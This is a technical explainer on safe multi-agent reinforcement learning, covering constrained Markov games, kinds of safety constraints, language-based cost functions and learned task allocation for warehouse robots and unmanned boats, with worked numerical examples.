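# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for task allocation and resource management

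## How a team of agents learns, and how limits enter the problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this to several decision-makers in one environment, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or the transmitters of a wireless network. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning adds limits, such as a minimum distance between vehicles or a maximum load on a power line. The aim is to get as much reward as possible without violating these limits.

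Task allocation (who does which job) and resource management (who may use a scarce charger, aisle or cable, and when) are two practical uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning. In both, what one agent does limits what the others can do. A job that one robot takes is no longer available to the others, and a robot on a charger keeps the next one waiting.

### One robot

In a warehouse with four robots, two chargers and a steady stream of orders, each robot must repeatedly decide whether to fetch the next item or recharge. Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, simulated this choice in the warehouse of a hygiene-paper producer, 150 by 80 metres, with three charging stations along one wall and 400,000 orders over 89 days. They capped the backlog at 330 retrieval orders and 240 deliveries. The backlog exceeded these caps under fixed rules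 that sent robots to charge at 20 per cent battery and kept them there until they reached at least 80 per cent. Calling robots back once they were half charged, if orders were waiting and no robot was free, cut average service time by a third compared with always charging to full.

The standard model for one agent in such a setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts, $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. A state $s$ in $S$ holds everything that matters for what happens next, including positions, battery levels, open orders and occupied chargers. An action $a$ in $A$ is the robot's choice. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number that the robot receives, here 1 for each delivered item, and the discount factor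 $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its expected return is the total of discounted rewards, averaged over everything that chance may do:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\big].$$

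Here $r_t$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value when the robot follows $\pi$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest $J$, which can depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose a robot with an almost empty battery can either deliver one more item and then stop permanently, for a return of 1, or charge for three steps and then deliver one item in each of the next five. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second plan has a return of $0.9^3 + \dots + 0.9^7 \approx 2.99$, so charging is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its return is only about 0.24, so the best policy is to deliver one item and let the battery run flat.

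### Four robots

All four robots now learn. The usual model for agents with a common goal is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) sets out in full in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, forming a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The probability of each next state depends on the whole joint action. Each agent then receives its own partial observation of the new state, and the team receives one shared reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. A robot may detect its own battery level and the aisle ahead, but not that another robot is already heading to the last free charger.

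A single observation seldom reveals the state, so an agent usually does better to base its choice on its history $h_i$, the record of its past actions and observations. If each agent $i$ follows its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Under such a product policy, each agent draws its action independently of the others, given what it knows. In the broad sense, a joint policy is any rule for choosing the team's combined action, and it may make the agents' choices depend on one another. For example, one coin toss could decide whether robots 1 and 2 charge or robots 3 and 4 do. Amato, like many writers, also calls a product policy a "joint policy", so the term may have either meaning in a theorem.

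### Why learning together is harder

Suppose robot B charges in the morning, and robot A learns over many shifts that the charger is free at noon. If B then learns to charge at noon, A's estimate becomes outdated even though nothing in the building has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so the environment keeps changing as long as they keep learning. Proofs that single-agent methods converge to a good policy generally assume fixed transition probabilities, so they don't apply to agents that each learn independently.

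A single program that chose for all the agents would avoid the drift, but it would have too many joint actions to choose from. With five options each, four robots have $5^4 = 625$ joint actions, ten robots have almost ten million, and twenty have about $10^{14}$. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) ruled out a single controller for this reason in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, where dozens of robots and human pickers had to meet at the right shelf at the right time.

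Partial views make the problem much harder, since a policy must cover every history and not just every state. By Amato's counting rule, one agent with four actions, five possible observations and a memory of ten steps has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, histories and $4^{5^{10}}$ deterministic policies, a number with almost six million digits. An optimal policy for an ordinary Markov decision process can be found in polynomial time, whereas solving a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which in effect means doubly exponential time in the worst case. Practical algorithms settle for good policies instead of attempting the full search. Even so, Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, count team size and task length among the critical considerations for applying these methods.

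The shared reward brings a difficulty of its own: it hides who earned it. If the fleet delivers ten items while one robot drives in circles, all four robots receive the same ten points, and the circling robot's useless actions look as good as anyone's. A method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares what happened with what would have happened on average had one agent chosen differently and the rest had not:

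$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated return of a joint action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. Suppose the team can expect a return of 10 if robot 1 fetches and 4 if it charges, and the robot is equally likely to do either. The average is 7, so fetching gets a credit of 3. For the circling robot, $Q$ is the same whatever it does, so its credit is 0. According to Amato, newer methods tend to outperform COMA, but the problem it addresses remains and comes up again below as the question of which agent is to blame.

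### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative methods respond to these difficulties with centralised training and decentralised execution. Training typically takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and the algorithm may then use information about the whole team, including the true state and every agent's actions and policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and Amato notes that nobody has defined it formally.

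Many of these methods feed the central information into a critic, a second learned function that estimates how much return the team can still expect. The policies, or actors, use the critic's estimates to improve. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic is not used at execution, so it can take in all the available information as long as the policies do not.

Amato warns, however, against critics that receive the true state but not the agents' histories. In a standard test problem, agents stand before two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and they can listen for it before they open a door. A critic that receives only the tiger's location has just two situations to rate, and listening improves neither, so the agents learn to open a door without listening. This matters for safety because a critic with a full map of a warehouse would likewise give a robot no credit for slowing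 down to scan a blind corner. A critic that takes in both history and state avoids the bias. Central information does not always help, though, since centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform alike in practice.

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is among the best-known methods of this kind, and several safe algorithms build on it. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the parameters of a policy, usually a neural network, in small steps in the direction that raises expected return. The agents first act for a while with their current policies. The central critic then supplies the advantage $A$ of what they did, that is, how much better it turned out than expected. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, but only within bounds. With $q$ as the new probability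 of an action divided by the old one, each update maximises

$$\min\big(q A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $q$ off at the two bounds. If a robot chose the charger with probability 0.20 and that went well, then with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the update gains nothing by pushing the probability past 0.24. One lucky shift cannot overturn the policy. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tried the method on four cooperative benchmarks, among them StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi, and found it as good as or better than more elaborate rivals in most settings. Their formulation has a reward and no costs. Nothing in the update above keeps a robot away from a person or an occupied charger unless a designer has written that into the reward.

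### Adding limits

Writing it into the reward is the obvious remedy. It requires a price for each collision, however, and a price that is too low leaves collisions profitable. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. Beside the reward it has $m$ cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each a measure of unsafe behaviour or resource use, and a limit $d_k$ for each. The problem becomes

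$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_k(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, m.$$

A policy is feasible if it respects every limit. Many algorithms look for the best feasible policy by subtracting weighted costs from the reward and adjusting the weights as they learn.

Limits can make it best to choose at random. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman with proving in 1999 that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to be random. They mention this for problems with several limits, but an example with one limit is enough to show it. Suppose a robot chooses one route per shift. The busy aisle allows ten deliveries and brings one near miss, while the quiet aisle allows six deliveries and brings none. The limit is an average of 0.25 near misses per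 shift. Always taking the busy aisle would break the limit, and always taking the quiet one yields six deliveries per shift. A robot that picks the busy aisle with probability one quarter meets the limit and averages seven. It still has a near miss on about one shift in four, which the limit permits but the people in the aisle may not accept. Stricter constraints exist, up to a ban on any violation at any moment.

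The multi-agent form is the constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give the team one shared reward and each agent $i$ its own costs $C^i_j(s, a^i)$ with its own limits $c^i_j$, so that the team maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to

$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\right] \le c^i_j \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every cost } j.$$

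This suits a wireless network in which each transmitter has its own budget, an example from *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025). Each agent's cost depends on the state and on that agent's own action. The other agents' actions affect that cost only later, through the states that follow.

Other limits apply to the team as a whole. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) consider three warehouse robots that carry one large payload past an obstacle. The payload can hit the obstacle without any single robot crashing, so their version of the game has one cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$, which depends on the joint action, and one budget $d$ for the whole team. However, a team cost measures how badly the team did without identifying whose action was responsible. In their example, spreading the penalty equally over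 the three robots leaves them deadlocked in front of the obstacle, when one should have pushed sideways while the other two kept going.

The choice between these two forms matters. In the earlier example of four robots and two chargers, suppose each robot may head for the chargers in at most half of its decisions. If each robot decides by tossing its own fair coin, every robot meets its limit, and on average two robots head for the chargers. But the chance that three or four go at once and block the aisle is 5 in 16, or 31 per cent. A joint policy that alternates, with robots 1 and 2 going in one step and robots 3 and 4 in the next, gives each robot the same share of charging and never blocks the aisle. Both policies meet the four separate limits equally, but a team cost of 1 for every blocked step distinguishes them. Gu and colleagues give a plainer example, in which two cars that are each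 safe alone become dangerous together because both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other.

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try the wrong thing, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a warehouse floor. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore include both training and deployment in the goal of safe reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of their algorithm, that every policy produced during training stays within the limits, but those limits apply to each agent's expected costs. It remains to ask what can be guaranteed about the team's joint behaviour, both during training and after deployment.

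## What a safety constraint can demand of a team

Suppose a warehouse fleet runs 10,000 missions a year, and its operator limits the expected number of collisions to 0.1 per mission. A fleet that exactly meets this limit has about 1,000 collisions a year. Other constraints would allow far fewer collisions, and a different constraint with the same 0.1 threshold could allow more.

To compare them, let $c_t$ be the number of collisions at step $t$ of a mission and $C$ the total over the whole mission.

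| Constraint | Exact requirement | What 10,000 missions may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.1$ | About 1,000 collisions, in any pattern |
| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}(C \ge 1) \le 0.1$ | About 1,000 missions with collisions, and any number of collisions in each |
| Limit at every step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t = 0) = 1$ for every $t$ | No collisions during the missions |
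| Safety for all future time | The state starts in a collision-free set and never leaves it | No collisions during the missions or afterwards |
| Rule in temporal logic | For example, "never collide, and deliver every order eventually" | No collisions, and no order that waits forever |

### Totals and chances

A limit on the expected total treats two cases the same if, out of 10,000 missions, 1,000 have one collision each in the first case and 100 have a pile-up of ten in the second. The chance that a mission includes a collision is 10 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. Operators who fear pile-ups can instead limit conditional value at risk, a measure described by Kushwaha and colleagues. Here, it is the average number of collisions over a chosen share of the worst missions. For the worst 1 per cent, that average is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a cap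 of 2 would rule out the pile-ups.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts as only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. A limit of 0.1 on the discounted total therefore permits a collision at that step in about three missions out of four. The figures in the table are undiscounted.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how expected totals and chances are related. Applied to the fleet, their argument is

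$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{P}(c_t \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}[c_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[C].$$

By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. Because collisions come in whole numbers, the chance of a collision is also no more than the expected number of collisions. A fleet with at most 0.1 expected collisions per mission therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of any collision. But a fleet can meet the 10 per cent limit and still exceed 0.1 expected collisions. If 1 per cent of missions end in a pile-up of 20 collisions and the rest have none, the fleet has 0.2 expected collisions per mission. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two constraints are not equivalent.

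Algorithms often constrain the expected total instead of using chance constraints, which are hard to handle directly. This is safe but can reject policies that the chance constraint would accept. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues that methods built on expected totals often struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching unsafe states.

It also matters whether the probability of safety applies to each step or to a whole mission. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint for each step. Suppose a mission has 1,000 steps, and each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Then only about 37 per cent of missions ($0.999^{1000}$) are free of violations.

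### Every step, and all the steps after

Some safety limits must hold at all times, not only on average. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples limits on the torque of a robot's motors, the voltage in a power grid and the distance between vehicles. A motor that exceeds its torque limit even once may never work again.

A team can satisfy a limit at every step until a violation is already unavoidable. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Each needs 2 metres to stop, so if they must stay half a metre apart, they have to start braking when they are 4.5 metres apart. At 3 metres they are still within the limit, but nothing they do can prevent a violation. Requiring safety for all future time excludes such states. It requires a set of safe states that the team's policy never leaves, and barrier functions, discussed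 below, are one way to describe such a set.

A small chance of failure per mission is no substitute for an absolute guarantee. If each mission carries a 0.1 per cent risk of collision, the chance of completing 10,000 independent missions without one is about 1 in 22,000. However, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero in a random environment. For example, a wheel may slip on a wet floor, so an absolute guarantee needs an assumption about how bad the slip can be.

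Temporal logic adds the order of events. In linear temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ "until". Three rules for the warehouse might be:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{in}_1 \wedge \text{in}_2)$: robots 1 and 2 are never in the narrow aisle together.
- $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{near miss} \rightarrow (\text{stopped}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{cleared}))$: after a near miss, the robots stand still until a supervisor clears them, and the clearance does come.
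- $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{order} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{delivered})$: every order is eventually delivered.

A fleet that never leaves its chargers satisfies all the purely numerical limits in the table but breaks the delivery rule. The near-miss rule requires memory, because whether a robot may move depends on what happened earlier. Designers can translate such a rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far the rule has progressed, and add the automaton's condition to the state. Shields, also covered later, can then enforce the rule.

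### Soft and hard

Brunke and colleagues rank safety constraints, from strongest to weakest, as hard, probabilistic and soft. A hard constraint must hold in every case, while a soft one must hold on average. They classify a limit on expected total cost as soft.

A constraint can be hard or soft whether it applies to each moment or to a total. "No more than one collision in any mission" is a hard budget, yet it allows up to 10,000 collisions in 10,000 missions, ten times as many as the soft budget's average of 0.1 per mission. A cap on the expected cost of each step is instantaneous but soft.

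*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation would be catastrophic, as with a car crash or a voltage limit. Hard constraints require an accurate model and a safe action that is always available, and they make the system more cautious. Soft constraints suit preferences, recoverable errors and exploration in a simulator. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they also need no explicit model, because the agent learns about safety from experience. The 2025 review advises combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on actions in operation.

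### During training and afterwards

A limit may apply to the finished policy, to every policy tried during training, or to both. Suppose the fleet trains on the real floor for 20,000 missions and averages 0.5 collisions per mission before settling at 0.1. Training then causes 10,000 collisions, as many as the finished policy would cause in ten years.

Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm in their survey guarantees safety during training. Among the methods that learn by interaction under an expected budget, they credit only DOPE with this guarantee. Most of the methods they list for a fixed limit at every step have it. Training on stored data avoids the issue because the agent doesn't act while it learns, but the finished policy may still be unsafe.

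Guarantees during training can be expensive. Mestres and colleagues prove one for a single robot whose first policy is already safe. With high probability, the violation in every later policy stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the algorithm's estimates and on a sampling error. The sampling error shrinks as the robot runs more trial missions before each update. To keep it to $\epsilon$ over $K$ updates with total failure probability $K\bar\delta$, the number of trial missions per update must be at least

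$$N \ge \frac{2B^2 \ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $B$ is the largest value that one mission can contribute to the estimate. With $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, 1,000 updates and 95 per cent confidence overall, this comes to about 226,000 missions before each update. A further condition, on the accuracy of the gradient, grows with the number of parameters in the policy. The method worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

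### Each agent and the team

In the earlier example of four robots and two chargers, the team could block the aisle even though every robot met its average limit. Individual limits can fail in the same way even when every robot is certain to obey them at every step. Suppose four charging bays share one cable that can carry 30 kilowatts, and each robot may draw at most 10. If all four robots charge at full power at once, they draw 40 kilowatts, the breaker trips, and the whole fleet loses its power supply.

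Dividing the cable's capacity into four fixed shares of 7.5 kilowatts would prevent overload, but it would limit two robots charging alone to 15 kilowatts in total when they could safely draw 20. A limit on the sum, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \le 30$, would let them draw the full 20, but then each robot needs to know what the others are drawing, or someone has to coordinate them. When demand is uncertain, the team may only be able to limit the probability of overload, which a later section covers.

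Individual risks add up across a team. If each of 20 robots has a 1 per cent chance of a collision per mission, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one robot collides is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. By Boole's inequality, it cannot exceed 20 per cent even if the risks are not independent. To guarantee a 1 per cent limit for the team using this bound, each robot would have to keep its own risk to 0.05 per cent. Readers therefore need to know the size of the fleet to judge the team's risk from a per-robot limit.

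### What the agents can measure

A robot can check its speed or battery level against a limit, but it cannot measure the probability that someone will step out from behind a shelf. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint explicit when a formula allows a direct numerical check, and implicit when there is no such formula. For an implicit constraint, the agent has to learn a function that judges whether an action is acceptable in a given state (*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and that function can be wrong.

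Estimating the probability of a rare event also takes a lot of data. An operator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the collision risk is below 0.1 per cent per mission needs about 3,000 independent missions without a collision, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The operator has to restart the count whenever the policy changes.

Even a cost that is easy to measure can be hidden from the agent that needs it. *SCPO* (2023) gives an example of a task with ten steps and a total budget of 5. An agent that cannot see how much it has already spent has to guess when to stop. The remedy is to include the running total in the state. Wachi and colleagues use the same idea to turn a hard budget into a limit at every step. If $\eta_t$ is what remains of the budget, then

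$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = d,$$

and the total stays within the budget $d$ exactly when no step costs more than $\eta_t$. Without discounting, this is ordinary bookkeeping.

A safety budget is harder to track when a team shares it. If four robots share a budget of five fast charges per shift, a robot that has used two cannot tell whether three are left or none unless it knows how many the others have used. During centralised training, the algorithm has access to the total. Once the robots act on their own observations, they can stay within the shared budget only if they communicate, receive fixed shares or follow a schedule.

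### Where the limits come from

Some limits come from equipment, such as a cable's rating, and others from law. In most research, an engineer writes a cost function for each limit by hand. This is straightforward for a collision, but less so for a traffic rule such as "keep left unless overtaking".

A cost function can also come from examples. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* describes a method that assumes the reward is known and infers from experts' behaviour which costs they kept low. If experienced drivers never use a shorter aisle, the method can infer that something is wrong with it. But recordings of one driver at a time would not show how many vehicles may share an aisle. Asking people for feedback has a similar weakness because, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, constraints that rarely apply are hard to convey that way.

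People usually state rules in words. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a single agent to follow written rules (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, 2020). One part of their system turned the text into a representation of forbidden states, and another chose the actions. Wang, Fang and colleagues extended this approach to teams with a method called SMALL (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, AAAI 2026).

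SMALL turns a written rule into a cost. A large language model first condenses the rule into one clear sentence. A smaller model converts the sentence into a vector of numbers, after training that places rules with similar meanings close together. A hand-written program describes each agent's surroundings in words, and the smaller model converts this description into a vector too. A further language model then judges whether the agent is breaking the rule. The predicted cost for agent $i$ is

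$$\hat c_t^{\,i} = v_t^i \cdot \max(0, m_t^i),$$

where $v_t^i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $m_t^i$ measures how closely the situation matches the rule. SMALL adds up the agents' costs, subtracts the weighted total from the team's reward and trains the policies with MAPPO or a related algorithm, HAPPO.

Wang and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments, called LaMaSafe. In the grid world, agents look for balls among lava, water and grass, and a written rule states which of these to avoid. In a continuous environment, robots drive or walk to moving goals without touching hazards or each other. On a simulated motorway, five learning cars share the road with five others under four rules from the UK Highway Code.

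In one task with two walking robots, HAPPO alone averaged 22.4 violations per episode and SMALL averaged 5.8, while reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. Replacing the vector for the rule with random numbers raised violations to 34.5, which suggests that the content of the rule mattered. Without the yes-or-no judgement on violations, the agents became overcautious, and violations fell slightly to 4.8 but reward dropped to 5.1. These are averages over three runs with wide margins of error. The reward figures are also hard to interpret because the paper defines reward in this environment as minus the distance to the goal, which can never be positive.

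The comparison favours SMALL because plain HAPPO received the rule as an input but no penalty for breaking it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) also compared SMALL with methods that learned from the true costs in an earlier version of the work, *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. SMALL mostly did about as well as those methods or slightly worse. Where it did better, they suspected that its cost predictor had wrongly accepted some risky but rewarding actions, such as passing close to a hazard.

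A basic weakness of the design is that training limits only the predicted cost, so a violation that the language model misses goes unpenalized. SMALL also treats "avoid collisions", which sounds like a hard rule, as a soft limit on the expected total cost. At 5.8 violations per episode, 10,000 episodes would contain about 58,000 violations. Wang and colleagues state that SMALL "does not provide formal safety guarantees" and suggest combining it with shields or barrier functions. They mainly test rules about one agent's surroundings or about pairs of agents, and leave limits on shared resources to future work.

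## Assigning tasks with learned policies

Task allocation means deciding which robot does which task, and often in what order. The aim is usually to minimise either the robots' total working time or the makespan, which is the time until the last robot has finished. An allocation also has its own constraints. For example, a robot without a gripper cannot pick up a box, and two robots should not drive to the same order. A robot that has access only to its own choice cannot check whether another robot has chosen the same order.

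### Kinds of allocation problem

Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić published the standard classification of multi-robot task allocation problems in 2004. It has three axes, as summarised in *SADCHER* (Bichler, Matoses Gimenez and Alonso-Mora, 2025).

| Axis | Simpler case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Single-task: a forklift carries one pallet at a time | Multi-task: a robot delivers a parcel and measures the temperature on the way |
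| Tasks | Single-robot: one robot fetches a box | Multi-robot: two robots lift a long beam together |
| Assignment | Instantaneous: each free robot gets one task now | Time-extended: each robot gets a sequence of tasks for the shift |

A 2013 extension by Korsah, Stentz and Dias added a fourth axis for whether the value of a task to one robot depends on what the other robots are doing. It does when two robots make deliveries through the same narrow aisle, because they slow each other down.

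### Exact assignment and auctions

Suppose two robots must do one task each, and the times in minutes are as follows.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot 2 | 2 | 9 |

A greedy rule assigns the quickest robot-task pair first, so robot 1 does task A in 1 minute. Robot 2 is left with task B, which takes it 9 minutes, for a total of 10. If the robots swap tasks, each takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. If both robots start at the same time, the swap also cuts the makespan from 9 minutes to 2.

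Two robots have only two possible assignments, but twenty robots with twenty tasks have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest one without listing them all. It uses the fact that subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the total of every assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the best. Subtracting 1 from robot 1's row, 2 from robot 2's row and then 1 from the column for task B gives

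$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 7 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries for robot 1 with task B and robot 2 with task A are now zero. No entry is negative, so no other assignment can be better. The subtracted numbers add up to 4, the optimal total. Larger tables may need more rounds, but the running time grows only as about the cube of the number of robots. The subtracted numbers work like prices, and a later section shows how agents that adjust such prices while learning can cycle between assignments.

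Auctions can assign tasks without a central table. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, the robots reply with bids, and the manager gives the task to the best bidder. The order of announcements can affect the total time. If the manager announces task A first, robot 1 wins it with a bid of 1 minute and robot 2 gets task B, for a total of 10 minutes. If the manager announces task B first, robot 1 wins B and robot 2 gets A, for a total of 4 minutes. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) is a more elaborate auction without a manager. Each robot lists tasks that it could do quickly, neighbouring robots compare bids, and a robot that has been outbid gives up the task.

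A learned allocator is worth training only if it beats these methods, and it is most likely to do so when a fixed table of costs describes the problem poorly. A fixed table can still be enough when durations are uncertain, because the Hungarian algorithm minimises the average total time if it has the correct average for each robot-task pair. These averages are not enough to minimise the average makespan. If two robots each take either 2 or 10 minutes, independently and with equal probability, each averages 6 minutes, but the average makespan is 8 minutes.

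New tasks also make allocation harder, because a robot that accepts a minor job now may be the only one able to do an urgent job that arrives five minutes later. Some tasks also need several robots. If two robots must work on a beam together, the time one spends on it depends on when the other arrives. General-purpose solvers can handle such cases exactly, but slowly. In tests by Bichler and colleagues with only 3 robots and 8 tasks, an exact solver took 76 seconds on average and up to 12 minutes. Beyond 7 robots and 10 tasks, it found no solution within an hour.

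### Inside a learned allocator

A learned allocator does most of its computation during training. *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for teams of unmanned boats that gather data, carry goods and carry out maintenance. Storms at unknown locations slow the boats and disrupt their radios. Each boat uses its own copy of the trained network to choose a new task whenever it is free.

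The network first encodes every boat and task as a vector of numbers. A boat's vector reflects its position, capabilities and estimated travel time. A task's vector reflects its location, the capabilities it needs and which of these its assigned boats do not yet cover. Because storms make the travel time estimates unreliable, a learned gate multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, so the network can learn to reduce the influence of misleading inputs.

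The next operation, called attention, updates each boat's vector with information from other vectors. The network computes a query $q$ for the boat, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every item $j$ that may be relevant to it. It then takes a weighted sum of the values, with weights

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. An item gets a large weight if its key matches the query well. The network applies attention among the boats first and then between boats and tasks. The vector of a free boat can therefore reflect that another boat is already waiting for help at a maintenance job.

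The network then scores each task against the boat's final vector and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula. If tasks A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

*MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Huang and Shen, 2026) describes MDGAM, a related allocator for robots with limited radio range. MDGAM masks infeasible tasks at this point by setting their scores to $-\infty$, which gives them a probability of exactly zero. If the robot lacks the tool for task A, the probabilities for B and C rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. The robot draws a task at random from these probabilities during training and takes the most probable one in operation.

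Lin and colleagues give no reward until the mission ends. The reward is then minus the length of the mission, with further deductions for unfinished tasks and for sending more capability to a task than it needs. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k),$$

where $R$ is the reward of one run, $b$ is the average reward over several runs of the same mission, and $a_k$ is the choice made on observation $o_k$. Suppose four runs take 80, 90, 100 and 110 steps and there are no deductions. The average is 95, so the choices in the fastest run get a weight of 15 and become more probable, while those in the slowest get a weight of $-15$. Every choice in a run gets the same weight, so the credit problem described earlier remains, and training needs many runs to average it out.

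*MDGAM* similarly compares the result on each of four equivalent versions of a problem, for example with the map rotated, with the average of the other three. In tests with 7 agents and 100 tasks at medium radio range, agents trained this way completed 82.9 tasks on average, compared with 82.0 for the same network trained with MAPPO.

### What a mask guarantees

The mask in *MDGAM* excludes tasks that need a capability the agent lacks, that it cannot reach in time, or that would make it return late to its depot. It also excludes tasks the agent knows another agent has taken. The agent can never select a masked task, even early in training, so the mask enforces a hard constraint on each choice.

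This guarantee is limited by what the agent knows. Agents in *MDGAM* can exchange information only if they are within radio range or other agents can relay their messages. Two agents that are out of contact may choose the same task, and neither mask will prevent it. The task then does not count for the agent that arrives later, so its trip is wasted.

Agents that communicate well can still pick the same task if they choose simultaneously. If two robots each independently choose task B with probability 0.73 and task C with probability 0.27, the chance that they pick the same task is $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or about 61 per cent. The charger example showed the same weakness of a product policy. Agents in *MDGAM* avoid it while they are in contact because each chooses only after finishing its previous task and accounts for the others' known choices.

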